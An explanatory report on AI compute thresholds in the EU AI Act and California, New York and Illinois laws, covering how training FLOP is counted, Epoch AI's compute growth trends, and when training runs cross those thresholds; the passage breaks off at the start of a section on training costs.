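# When Frontier AI Training Reaches Regulatory Thresholds: Compute, Cost and Spending Trends

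## What training scales trigger regulation?

A compute threshold is an amount of computation, set by law, above which a company training an artificial intelligence (AI) model takes on extra duties. These may include testing the model for dangerous abilities, publishing a safety plan and reporting serious incidents to a public authority. The European Union sets its threshold at 10^25 arithmetic operations, while California, New York and Illinois set theirs ten times higher, at 10^26. Several laws and proposals add a financial threshold, based on either the cost of training or the company's annual revenue.

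Training thresholds entered American policy in October 2023, when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI. Six more thresholds followed in under three years. The federal government has since withdrawn both of its thresholds, and California's governor vetoed one that the state legislature had passed. The remaining four are in the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, which already apply, and the New York and Illinois laws, which take effect on 1 January 2027.

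### Measuring a training run

A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, is a very long list of numbers called parameters and a fixed recipe for combining them. Training sets these numbers. The developer feeds in text as tokens (words or pieces of words), the model predicts the next token, and software adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. A training run repeats this over trillions of tokens, on thousands of chips, for weeks or months. It usually starts with pre-training, a long stage on broad data that gives the model its general abilities. Post-training follows and includes fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and software rewards the good attempts.

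Training a model consists of additions and multiplications. One such operation on numbers with a decimal point is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the total across training is the model's training compute. FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures the speed of a chip or cluster. An H100, a widely used AI chip from Nvidia, has a peak speed of about 989 trillion FLOP/s, but calculating training compute also requires knowing how many chips ran and for how long. Executive Order 14110 used both units, setting thresholds of 10^26 operations for models and 10^20 operations per second for computing clusters. Neither threshold is stricter than the other, because they measure different things.

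Developers have two usual ways to count training compute, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out both. One works from the design of the model:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

In the formula C ≈ 6PD, C is training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The factor of six counts the operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about four more. The Commission's example is a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, which comes to about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. The formula holds for dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. For a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only part of its network, P has to be the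 number of parameters active per token, often a small fraction of the advertised size.

The other way works from the hardware:

C = N × H × U × L

N is the number of chips, H their peak speed, U the utilisation (the share of peak speed that the run achieves) and L the run's length in seconds. Utilisation stays well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. The Commission uses this formula to calculate that a language model trained for 370,000 chip-hours on H100s, at an assumed 50% utilisation, took 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. At the same peak speed per chip and the same utilisation, 10,000 H100s would need about 23 days to reach 10^25 FLOP and about 234 days to reach 10^26. Under the other formula, a dense model with 100 billion parameters reaches 10^25 FLOP after roughly 17 trillion tokens.

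A developer can take these inputs from its own records, while outsiders mostly have to estimate them. Even the developer's figure is approximate, and the Commission accepts any method as long as the provider judges its estimate accurate to within 30%. With that margin, a provider that estimates 8 × 10^24 FLOP could actually be at 1.04 × 10^25, which is over the threshold. The Commission expects providers whose estimates fall below the threshold to keep monitoring their compute usage as training proceeds.

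The Commission wants every operation counted equally, whatever its numerical precision, so switching to the coarser, faster number formats suited to newer chips does not lower a developer's compute count. The American laws have a similar effect because they count "integer or floating-point operations". The Commission also excludes recomputation, where developers repeat some calculations to save memory. A count based on hardware use can include that repeated work if the developer's utilisation figure covers everything the chips did.

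### Why lawmakers count operations

A law on dangerous AI models could define them by what they can do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms all others that have been in wide deployment for at least 12 months, as reported in *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026). But nobody can make this comparison until the model exists, and by then the developer has paid for the training and may already be using the model in-house.

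Developers can estimate compute before training starts, because they have to reserve chips well before a large run and so know roughly how many operations it will take. The EU's AI Act gives this as a reason for using a compute threshold in its recitals, the explanatory preamble. The European Commission therefore says that providers should estimate their total before the large pre-training run starts, and notify the Commission within two weeks if the estimate is above the threshold. Compute also combines the size of the model and the amount of data in one number, so the law doesn't need a separate threshold for each.

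California's legislators wrote a similar preference into SB 53. The enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires the state's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year and consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Compute does well on the first two criteria but is weaker on verification. Rijo calls compute "easy to count and hard to fake", but it is easy to count mainly for the company that owns the logs.

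The Commission itself calls training compute an imperfect proxy for a model's generality and capabilities, and its guidelines include cases where the proxy fails. Besides the 10^25 FLOP threshold, the Commission uses a lower one, 10^23 FLOP, as a sign that a model is "general-purpose" and that the Act's basic duties apply. But a model trained with 10^24 FLOP only to transcribe speech would not count as general-purpose if transcription is all it can do well, even though its compute is ten times the lower threshold. A fixed threshold may also affect how companies plan their training. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* reports that critics worry companies will size their runs to finish just under 10^26 FLOP. Developers could do this because they can estimate a run's compute in advance, which also lets them notify early.

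### The thresholds and their status

| Rule | Compute line | Money test | What the line does | Dates and status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26 operations (10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data) | None | Required developers to report to the federal government | President Biden signed it on 30 October 2023; President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025 |
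| EU AI Act, Article 51 | More than 10^25 FLOP | None | Creates a presumption that the model poses systemic risk | In force since 1 August 2024; duties for these models since 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 |
| California SB 1047 | More than 10^26 operations | Training cost above $100 million, in addition to the compute line | Would have required safety measures before training | Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024 |
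| US AI Diffusion Framework | 10^26 operations | None | Would have required licences to export the parameters of closed models | The Commerce Department issued it in January 2025 and announced its rescission in May 2025 |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million brings heavier duties | Defines a frontier model and its developer | Governor Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025; in force since 1 January 2026 |
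| New York RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10^26 operations | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Governor Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 and the amendment on 27 March 2026; effective 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10^26 operations | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Governor Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026; effective 1 January 2027 |

The European figure comes from Article 51(2) of the AI Act. The European Commission can amend it but had not done so in the version of the law consolidated on 27 July 2026, which appears on the Commission's *Article 51* page. A model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and so to be a general-purpose model with systemic risk, unless its provider persuades the Commission otherwise. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it judges the model's capabilities or impact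 equivalent. The American state laws allow no such exceptions and define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

All the American thresholds use the same compute figure, which originated in Executive Order 14110. The Illinois threshold mirrors the order's, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. The federal government abandoned the figure in January 2025 and has not replaced it, but it is now in the statutes of three states. A 2026 executive order on frontier models set up a voluntary scheme and left the director of the National Security Agency to set a compute figure, if there is to be one, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

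SB 1047 was the most demanding of the failed measures. According to the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* page, the bill would have required developers to build in the means for a full shutdown and write a safety and security protocol before they began training a covered model. In his veto message, Governor Newsom objected that regulating only the largest and most expensive models might give the public false comfort, since smaller specialised models could be as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which keeps the 10^26 threshold and mostly requires disclosure.

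New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and the governor signed it that December on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley, reports that she later signed the amendment. The amending bill, reproduced on the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* page, replaced the entire original article with one much closer to California's law. Accounts from 2025 therefore describe the original version, which never took effect. Brookings, for example, gives maximum penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but the final text sets them at $1 million and $3 million. The final law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the state's online code, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026).

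Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes Illinois's SB 315 as the third state law on a common template. The engrossed bill, an earlier version of the act published as the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, has the same compute threshold and revenue test as California's law. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* confirms the 10^26 compute threshold for the signed act. Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)* gives the dates of signature and entry into force.

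### Operations, money, or both

SB 1047 would have applied only to models that were trained with more than 10^26 operations and whose training cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. The original RAISE Act used a similar pairing. Because both conditions had to be met, a developer that reached 2 × 10^26 operations for $80 million would have had no obligations under SB 1047. Such cases would have become more common as chips improved and each dollar bought more computation.

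A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly used the same two thresholds but required a model to exceed only one of them, either 10^26 operations or $100 million in compute cost. That definition covers the $80 million model. It also covers a model that used only 6 × 10^25 operations but cost $150 million, perhaps because the developer rented chips at a high price or ran them inefficiently. Neither model would be covered if the bill required exceeding both thresholds.

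The laws that passed in the three states dropped training cost and instead consider the combined gross revenue of the developer and its affiliates in the preceding calendar year. Revenue determines which duties apply to developers already over 10^26, not whether a model is in scope. A "frontier developer" has basic duties, while a "large frontier developer", with revenue above $500 million, has those and many more. The AI industry has produced several companies with billions of dollars from investors and almost no sales. A company like this can train well past 10^26 and have only the basic duties until the year after its revenue passes $500 million.

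The Illinois bill puts several duties on every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, including a transparency report for each new frontier model and a 72-hour deadline for reporting critical safety incidents. Summaries of these laws often blur who is covered. McDermott, for example, describes the bill as applying to large frontier developers, as though a developer had to meet both the compute and revenue tests. That reading has some merit in practice, because the main civil penalties in both the Illinois bill and New York's law apply only to large frontier developers. A small developer above 10^26 has obligations in both states but faces much lighter penalties for ignoring them.

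### Which computation counts

All four surviving laws count more than pre-training compute. A rule limited to pre-training would miss a growing part of the work. The EU measures the cumulative compute used to train a model, which the European Commission interprets to mean that providers should generally count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. This includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and the generation of synthetic data (training material written by a model), except for synthetic data that is publicly accessible. Compute used to generate discarded data also counts. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the operations used to generate all 100, because it needed the full set to choose from.

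The Commission also lists computation that a provider may leave out. Safety evaluations don't count, because they test a model without improving it. Neither do experiments that only add to researchers' knowledge, including failed runs, or the training of auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers during reinforcement learning. A company's total computation can therefore be several times the amount counted under the law.

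The most consequential exclusion concerns distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger parent model. The compute used to train the parent does not count towards the smaller model. A company could therefore use 10^26 FLOP to train a parent, keep it unreleased, and sell a distilled model whose own count is 5 × 10^24. The compute used to generate the parent's outputs would appear to count, as synthetic data, but it will usually be far less than the compute used to train the parent. The distilled model would then fall below the European threshold even if it were nearly as capable as the parent. In such a case, the Commission could use its power to designate models individually.

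State laws in California, New York and Illinois all count the original training run plus "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* accordingly describes the California test as cumulative. A base model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations is not a frontier model, but it becomes one if its developer adds 3 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning, bringing the total to 1.1 × 10^26. The definitions don't mention synthetic data or failed runs. A developer in California could argue that generating training data is not part of a "training run", but would have to count it under EU rules, so the same model may have different official compute totals in the two jurisdictions.

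The rules differ when a company modifies another company's model. The European Commission treats the modifying company as a provider of the modified model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company cannot find or estimate that figure and the original is a systemic-risk model, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach this level and describes the threshold as forward-looking. SB 1047 used a fixed threshold, under which fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, would have produced a new covered model.

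SB 53 and the RAISE Act set no separate threshold for developers who modify existing models. Both define a frontier developer as a person who has trained a frontier model and who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the 10^26 specification. This most naturally means that the person's own computation must meet the threshold, so a start-up that lightly fine-tunes someone else's very large open model would not become a frontier developer. The Illinois bill is less clear on this because its definition omits the phrase about what the person has used. No court in the three states has yet decided the question.

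### The model or the developer

The EU classifies individual models, so a provider with one model at 3 × 10^25 FLOP and another at 5 × 10^24 has systemic-risk duties for the larger and ordinarily only the basic duties for the smaller. The European Commission treats everything the provider does to a model after the start of the large pre-training run, including work after release, as part of the same model's life, so the provider's duties continue through later versions until the model is withdrawn from use. These duties apply to models that a provider places on the EU market. A model that a company uses only in-house counts as on the market if its use is essential to a service for others or if it affects the rights of people in the EU.

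The state laws first classify the developer. A company that trains a single model above 10^26 is a frontier developer, whether or not it releases the model. Starting the training is enough, though in California and New York the company must intend to reach the threshold. The company in the distillation example, which kept its 10^26 parent model private, would be a frontier developer in California from the day it began training the parent. It would not have to publish a transparency report for a model it never deployed, but if its revenue exceeded $500 million, it would have to send the state regular summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

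Once a company has that status, most of the duties apply only to its frontier models, but some apply to the company itself. For instance, it may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk from its frontier models, and larger developers must have a written framework that covers those models as a group. A company usually can't avoid these laws by being located elsewhere. New York's law applies to frontier models that are "developed, deployed, or operating" at least partly in the state, with an exception for accredited universities doing academic research. Crowell & Moring concludes that in practice the three state laws reach any major developer whose models are accessible to users in those states.

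### What follows from crossing

In the EU, the provider of a systemic-risk model must evaluate it with standard methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against theft and attack. The documentation and copyright duties that apply to providers of most general-purpose models apply here too, without the exemptions for open-source models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* gives the same two figures.

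The American state laws impose lighter duties and rely largely on public disclosure. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model, including details such as the model's intended uses and restrictions, and must report critical safety incidents. California allows 15 days to report an incident, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. All three require notice within 24 hours if an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury. Large frontier developers must also publish a frontier AI framework that describes how they assess and control catastrophic risks. The laws define these as foreseeable and material risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

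New York and Illinois require large developers to file a disclosure statement and pay part of the cost of supervision. Only Illinois also requires a yearly audit by an independent third party, which Morrison Foerster identifies as the main difference from New York's and California's laws. In the engrossed text of the Illinois bill, the audit and framework requirements both begin on 1 January 2028, a year after the law takes effect. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Legislators cut it from $10 million in late amendments, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly.

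### One model under each rule

Suppose a company with revenue of $1 billion last year plans to train a dense model with 400 billion parameters on 21 trillion tokens. Training would require about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, or six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens. On 16,000 H100s at 50% utilisation, the run would take a little over ten weeks. The company has never trained anything larger, and it intends to sell the model in Europe and the United States in 2027.

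The planned training compute is five times the EU AI Act's threshold. The company should notify the Commission within two weeks of estimating the compute, before the large pre-training run begins, and give the estimate to two significant digits along with the method behind it. It can argue that the model poses no systemic risk because it will not match the most advanced models, but it bears the burden of proof, and its duties apply while the Commission considers the argument. Revenue does not affect the classification, but it sets the ceiling on fines, which at 3% of turnover would be $30 million.

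The model was trained with half the operations SB 53 requires for a frontier model, so it is not one. The company's $1 billion in revenue is irrelevant because the revenue test applies only to frontier developers, and the company is not one. The result is the same under the RAISE Act and SB 315 from 1 January 2027. The company does not owe any of the three states a framework, a transparency report or an incident report for this model.

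If the company uses another 6 × 10^25 operations for reinforcement learning, the model's total reaches 1.1 × 10^26 and all three state laws apply, even without a new pre-training run. Because its revenue is above $500 million, the company goes directly into the group with heavier obligations, and Illinois can require an audit. If its revenue were $300 million, it would owe the transparency report and incident reports, but not a framework or an audit. In the EU, the additional training doesn't change the model's classification because the model was already above the EU threshold, but the company would have to keep its risk assessment up to date.

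If the developer released the original model's parameters, a second company could train the model further with 2 × 10^25 FLOP. That is more than a third of the original 5 × 10^25 (about 1.7 × 10^25), so in the EU the second company would become the provider of a systemic-risk model and would have to submit its own notification. In California, New York and Illinois, the combined total of 7 × 10^25 would still be below the threshold, and neither company would have any obligations.

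## How fast has the compute used to train the largest models grown?

The compute used to train the largest AI models has grown by a factor of four to five each year for more than a decade. At that rate, the compute used in the largest training run grows from the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP to the American one of 10^26 in about 17 to 20 months. Most of the evidence comes from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps a public database of AI models. Developers of the largest models rarely publish their training compute, so many of the compute figures in the database are estimates, and some are very rough.

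### The measured trend

Epoch AI's most detailed analysis found that training compute grew by a factor of 4.1 a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 3.7 to 4.6. It covers 333 notable models released between 2010 and May 2024. Models count as notable if researchers cite them heavily, they set a record on a recognised test, many people use them, or they have historical importance. The analysts plotted the logarithm of each model's training compute against its release date and fitted a straight line, whose slope gives the yearly growth factor. To estimate how much the slope depended on which models were included, they refitted the line to many random resamples of the data, a method called bootstrapping.

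Thresholds as high as 10^26 concern only the top of this range. Training compute for models that were among the ten largest when they came out grew faster, by a factor of 5.3 a year (4.9 to 5.7). Counting the top five or the top twenty instead hardly changes the result. Growth at the top slowed around 2018, to a factor of about 4.2 a year from then until May 2024 (3.6 to 4.9). Epoch AI suggests, without much confidence, that researchers had earlier been running experiments far smaller than their hardware allowed, so they could scale up quickly. Beyond roughly 10^22 FLOP they needed large dedicated clusters, which take longer to build.

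The figure of 4.2 excludes AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's two Go-playing programs. Most of their compute went into simulating games, and including them lowers recent growth to 3.3 times a year. Epoch AI has since cut its compute estimates for both programs more than a hundredfold, from above 10^23 FLOP in *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) to below 10^21 in a later table. This revision strengthens the case for excluding them.

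Training compute for language models as a group grew much faster, by a factor of 9.5 a year from June 2017, because they started small and were catching up with the rest of the field. The largest of them caught up around the launch of OpenAI's GPT-3 in mid-2020. After that, compute growth for the top ten language models slowed to a factor of about 5.0 a year (3.1 to 7.3). Compute for the largest models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind also grew about fivefold a year, and for Meta's about sevenfold, but the intervals are wide because each company has so few models.

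Later updates give similar growth rates. Epoch AI ran a simpler regression on 428 notable models released up to September 2025 and obtained 4.7 times a year (4.3 to 5.2), although the text above the results gives 4.4. Release date explains 60% of the variation in that data, and the rest is scatter because developers release small and large models at the same time. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated on 5 November 2026, puts growth at five times a year for frontier language models since 2020, or a doubling every 5.2 months. A summary by Epoch AI gives the 90% interval as four to six. Epoch AI now counts a model as "frontier" if it was among the five largest when released, instead of the ten largest.

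These figures describe the largest models, which are not always the best ones. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) reports that most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute. That is growth of under 1.6 times a year, while the compute used in the largest runs was growing fivefold a year. Developers had found that they could improve performance more cheaply with extra post-training on a smaller model than with a bigger pre-training run. The trend in the largest models therefore gives a reasonable idea of when the first model will cross a threshold, but a company's leading product may cross it much later.

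The database also differs from the laws in how it counts fine-tuning compute. The legal totals include it, but the database lists it in a separate column, according to its documentation, Epoch AI's *Estimation*. The main figure for a model covers only pre-training and any base model the developer built on. This hardly mattered when post-training was about 1% of training compute, but a model with heavy reinforcement learning could have a legal count well above its main figure in the database.

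### Chips, money and time

Epoch AI split the growth in training compute for the largest models since 2018 into the terms of the hardware formula, N × H × U × L. The number of chips grew by a factor of 1.69 a year, the peak speed of each chip by 1.41 and the length of the run by 1.53. Because these factors multiply, their shares are measured on a log scale, where about 40% of the growth came from more chips, a third from longer runs and the rest from faster chips.

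Multiplying the three rates gives growth of 3.6 times a year, less than the 4.2 times a year that Epoch AI measured directly for the same period. Many models lack one or more of the three figures, so each rate comes from a slightly different set of models. Among models with all three, the product grew 4.3 times a year. Utilisation may have contributed a further factor of 1.1, but only 22 models had an estimate for it, and Epoch AI left it out of the breakdown.

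Developers can increase training compute by spending more or by getting more operations for each dollar. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) estimates that the compute used in the largest run has grown 4.6 times a year, while the purchase cost of the cluster behind it has grown about threefold a year. On a logarithmic scale, spending therefore accounts for over 70% of the growth. The remaining factor of about 1.5 has to cover both better price-performance and longer runs. Measured separately, these two seem to have contributed more than that, so the breakdown is less certain than the total.

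Some of the confusion comes from mixing the cost of buying a cluster with the amortised cost of a training run. The purchase cost is the same whether a run lasts one month or six, while the amortised cost covers only the share of the hardware's value that the run uses up, so it rises with the run's length. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* that amortised cost had grown 2.4 times a year since 2016, with a 95% interval of 2.0 to 3.1. Because this figure already reflects longer runs, multiplying it by both price-performance and run length would count them twice. Multiplying it by price-performance growth alone, at 1.3 to 1.4 times a year, gives compute growth of 3.1 to 3.4 times. Only the top of the cost interval, 3.1, brings the product up to the measured 4.2. The newer dashboard has training costs growing 3.5 times a year, which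 fits a fivefold rise in compute better than the 2.4 estimate does.

*Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year* (Rahman, 2024) is the source of the older estimate of price-performance growth, a factor of 1.3 a year. More recently, Epoch AI weighted 24 types of chip by how much buyers spent on each and found an improvement of 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. Nearly all of that improvement came after mid-2024. Until then, performance per dollar rose only about 6% a year, but it roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. A developer that built its cluster just before the change paid nearly twice as much per operation as one that waited a year.

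This newer measure multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each number it handles. If a developer switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers and gets twice as many operations per second, price-performance on this measure stays the same, but the legal count doubles because it includes every operation regardless of precision. Compute per dollar, as the laws define compute, can therefore grow somewhat faster than 49%.

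Even so, better chips alone would increase training compute slowly. If spending and run length stayed constant, price-performance improving by 30% to 49% a year would take six to nine years to raise the compute of the largest run tenfold.

Run length has less room to grow than spending. Epoch AI calculates that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, because a developer that started later could use better chips and methods. It expects the largest runs to reach that length around 2027. If run length grows by a factor of 1.53 a year until then, the largest runs of 2025 would have lasted a little under four months. In its study of scaling to 2030, Epoch AI assumes runs of two to nine months.

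### Estimating a run from outside

When a developer publishes a model's size and the amount of training data, outsiders can estimate the number of operations with the 6 × P × D formula. Epoch AI prefers this method because it needs the fewest assumptions. Meta published both numbers for Llama 3.1-405B, an open model with 405 billion parameters, and the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI grades such estimates "confident", meaning it sees a 90% probability that the true value is within a factor of three of the estimate. The error is usually smaller if the published numbers are right.

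The second method estimates compute from the hardware used and the training time. OpenAI reported that training its image model iGPT-L took the equivalent of about 2,500 days on one V100, an older Nvidia chip with a peak speed of 125 trillion FLOP/s. OpenAI didn't report utilisation, so Epoch AI assumed 30%, which gives 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. Large runs typically reach 30% to 50%, and at 50% the estimate would be 1.35 × 10^22 FLOP. Not knowing the utilisation rate therefore typically adds an error of less than a factor of two, and the estimate can still qualify as "confident".

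Estimates of training compute can be far off when the number of chips or the length of the run is a guess. Epoch AI grades an estimate "likely" if it may be out by a factor of ten and "speculative" if it may be out by a factor of 31. Its documentation gives GPT-4 as an example of a speculative estimate, because the hardware and duration come from second-hand reports. Epoch AI also labels the estimate "low-precision" in a separate list of large models. The central figure is 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about twice the European threshold, so GPT-4 would fall below the threshold if the estimate were three times too high.

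When a developer mentions what a model cost to train, researchers can use that figure instead of hardware details to estimate compute. Anthropic's comments suggest that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train. Epoch AI converted this into a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP. The range begins just above the European threshold and ends at the American one, so it helps determine whether European law applies but is nearly useless for California's.

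If a developer discloses nothing about a model, analysts can still estimate its training compute from its test scores. For models with known compute, they plot scores on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) against compute and fit an S-shaped curve. They then use the curve to estimate the undisclosed compute from the model's score. Epoch AI repeats this for every benchmark that has a score for the model and takes the median estimate.

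To check the method, the analysts left out models whose compute they knew and estimated it from the scores. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0. For Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, the estimate was 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP and the true value was 7.9 × 10^24. That error is slightly smaller than average, but it puts the model above the European threshold when its true compute was below it. The error was larger for V2, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which used 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP. That estimate was too high by a factor of 4.6.

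An overestimate like DeepSeek's is to be expected when a developer uses compute unusually efficiently. The curve shows how much compute the reference models needed for a given score, so if a newer method reaches that score with a third of the compute, the estimate will be three times too high. Algorithmic efficiency, meaning how much capability a given amount of training compute yields, keeps improving, so the error grows the newer a model is relative to the reference models. Epoch AI reduced the problem by using only reference models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. It declined to give a figure for Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro, which came out later than the models the method was meant for.

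Training compute is even harder to estimate for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1. They work through a problem at length before answering, so their benchmark scores partly reflect compute used after training. Epoch AI doesn't apply the benchmark method to them. It thinks the training compute for o1 and its successor o3 was probably above 10^25, based on the models they likely build on and the hardware OpenAI had, but it gives no specific estimate.

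Benchmark estimates can also be too low. For GPT-4.5, the method gave 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the American threshold, while Epoch AI's later table lists 2.1 × 10^26, which is above it and more than three times as much. Part of the reason is probably that the curve flattens as scores approach the maximum, so a small difference in score among the strongest models can correspond to a very large difference in compute.

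Most of these errors have little effect on the growth rate because it is estimated from hundreds of models over many years. If the estimate for one model is three times too high, the yearly growth factor between it and a model released two years earlier will be 1.7 times too high. Over 14 years, the same error raises the yearly factor by only 8%. This depends on the errors being random, and Epoch AI states that it assumes its estimates are unbiased. If the estimates for frontier models with undisclosed compute were all too high, the latest part of the trend would be too steep, and adding more of these models would not correct it.

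### From a growth rate to a date

Suppose the largest run so far used C operations and the record grows by a factor of g each year. After t years it will be C × g^t. Setting that equal to a threshold T and solving for t gives the time until the first crossing:

t = ln(T/C) / ln(g)

GPT-4, released in March 2023, was trained with an estimated 2 × 10^25 FLOP, one-fifth of the American threshold of 10^26. If training compute grew fivefold a year, the first model above the threshold should have arrived after t = ln(5)/ln(5) = 1 year, in March 2024. With fourfold growth, it should have taken 1.16 years, until May 2024. Rahman and colleagues, writing in April 2024, assumed fourfold growth and concluded that the top models would pass 10^26 FLOP that year.

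As far as anyone outside the companies can tell, no model had passed 10^26 FLOP by March 2024, when the fivefold trend reached that level. According to Epoch AI, the first model with an estimate above it was xAI's Grok-3, released 11 months later, in February 2025. Yet growth had not slowed. Epoch AI's list of large models puts Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, close to the 4.5 × 10^26 that the trend from GPT-4 gives for that month. Grok-3's estimate is 23 times that of GPT-4, which came out 23 months earlier, so compute grew about fivefold a year. Epoch AI's later table lowers Grok-3 to 3.5 × 10^26, which makes the growth about 4.3 times a year, still within the usual range.

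The date was wrong because the record moves in jumps. Epoch AI's later estimates give the following sequence since GPT-3, leaving out two increases of less than 10%:

| Model | Developer | Released | Estimated FLOP | Multiple of previous record | Months since previous record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | | |
| Jurassic-1-Jumbo | AI21 Labs | August 2021 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 1.2 | 14 |
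| FLAN 137B | Google | September 2021 | 2.0 × 10^24 | 5.4 | 1 |
| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 1.3 | 7 |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 8.4 | 11 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google DeepMind | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 2.4 | 9 |
| Grok-3 | xAI | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 7.0 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 1.4 | 5 |

From GPT-3 to Grok 4, the record for training compute grew by an average factor of 4.2 a year, but the growth was uneven. Three jumps of five to eight times account for most of the rise. The record jumps when a developer trains a very large model on a new cluster, then stays nearly flat until someone finishes the next cluster. Grok-3 was the first model to cross the 10^26 threshold, 14 months after Gemini Ultra set the previous record.

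More recent data would not have made the forecast accurate. Gemini Ultra was only a factor of two below the threshold, and fivefold annual growth from there gives a crossing date of May 2024, still nine months too early. An observer in January 2025 might have concluded that the trend had ended, since the compute record had grown only 2.4-fold in almost two years. Grok-3 returned the record to the trend a few weeks later.

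An error in C also shifts the date, by ln(error)/ln(g) years. At fivefold annual growth, an error of a factor of two shifts it by about five months, and a factor of three by about eight. A "speculative" estimate could be off by a factor of 31, which would shift the date by more than two years. The choice of g matters less when the threshold is close to the current record. In the GPT-4 example, the difference between fourfold and fivefold annual growth changed the date by only two months. If the threshold were a thousand times the current record, the same difference would change the date by about eight months.

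The formula also gives the wrong date for some legal purposes. Epoch AI's trend uses release dates, but some duties in Europe and California begin around the start of training. Because training runs last several months and testing follows, those duties can begin half a year or more before the public learns of the model.

As of September 2026, the largest known run was still Grok 4, according to Epoch AI's summary. If compute had kept growing fivefold a year after Grok 4, the largest run would have reached about 3 × 10^27 FLOP by then. From GPT-4 to September 2026, the largest known run grew only about 2.5 times a year. Fourteen months had passed since Grok 4, as long as the gap before Grok-3, so this may be another flat stretch before a jump. Growth may also have slowed, or a developer may have passed Grok 4 without publishing enough for an estimate.

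## When does a training run pass a cost threshold?

A training run of 10^26 FLOP costs roughly $100 million to $200 million at the rents that large customers paid for Nvidia's H100 chips in 2025 and 2026. The American compute threshold is therefore close to the $100 million cost threshold that some bills paired with it. Whether a run passes the compute or the cost threshold first depends on the price of chips, how efficiently the run uses them, and what the rule counts as cost. No law now in force has a threshold for training cost. The most detailed attempt was in California's SB 1047, which was vetoed.

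### Four prices for one run

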